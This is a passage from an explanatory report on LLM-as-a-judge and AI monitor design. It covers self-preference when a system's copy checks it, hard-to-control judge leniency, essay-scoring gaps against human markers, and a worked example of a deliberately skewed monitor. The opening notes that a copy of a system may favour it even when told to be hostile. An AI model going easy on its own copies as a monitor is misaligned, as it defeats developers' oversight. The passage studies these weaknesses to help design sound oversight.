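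A developer should therefore be wary of using a copy of a system to check it, even if the copy is told to be hostile. Training the copy differently may help, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's self-preference depends partly on the style of the answers and the data used late in its training.

### Can a developer set a judge's strictness?

Getting a chosen amount of strictness from an AI judge is harder than changing how strict it is, which looks easy. *SLMJury* (2026), for example, creates a strict judge by telling it to be highly critical and to lower the score when uncertain.

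*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of models, prompts and rating scales. Each classified between 92.7% and 98.3% of answers correctly, but their leniency varied widely. Replacing the shortest prompt with a long, detailed one cut the average leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. The choice of model affected leniency most. On one group of items, three models had a leniency rate of 0% and another had 100%. A developer could therefore choose an accurate judge and still have little idea how lenient it is.

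Essay marking shows the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI judges with human markers on Brazilian exam essays scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge gave 30 points more than the humans on average, and the strictest gave 189 points fewer. On another collection of essays, two trained human markers differed by no more than 1% of the scale on average, while the AI judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

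The developer could measure a judge's average strictness and adjust its scores to compensate, but on some sets of essays the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' varied with essay quality. In those sets, a single adjustment would be too large for some essays and too small for others. Strictness can also shift by accident. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering the scoring guide or relabelling the scores changed a judge's marks.

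In the earlier investment example, a monitor that acted last brought the client's loss to zero by aiming 0.2 below the right share. If the developer misses that setting by 0.1 in either direction, the client loses 0.01, compared with 0.04 under an unskewed monitor. If the developer misses by 0.2, the skew doesn't help her, and any larger error in the strict direction leaves her worse off than an unskewed monitor would.
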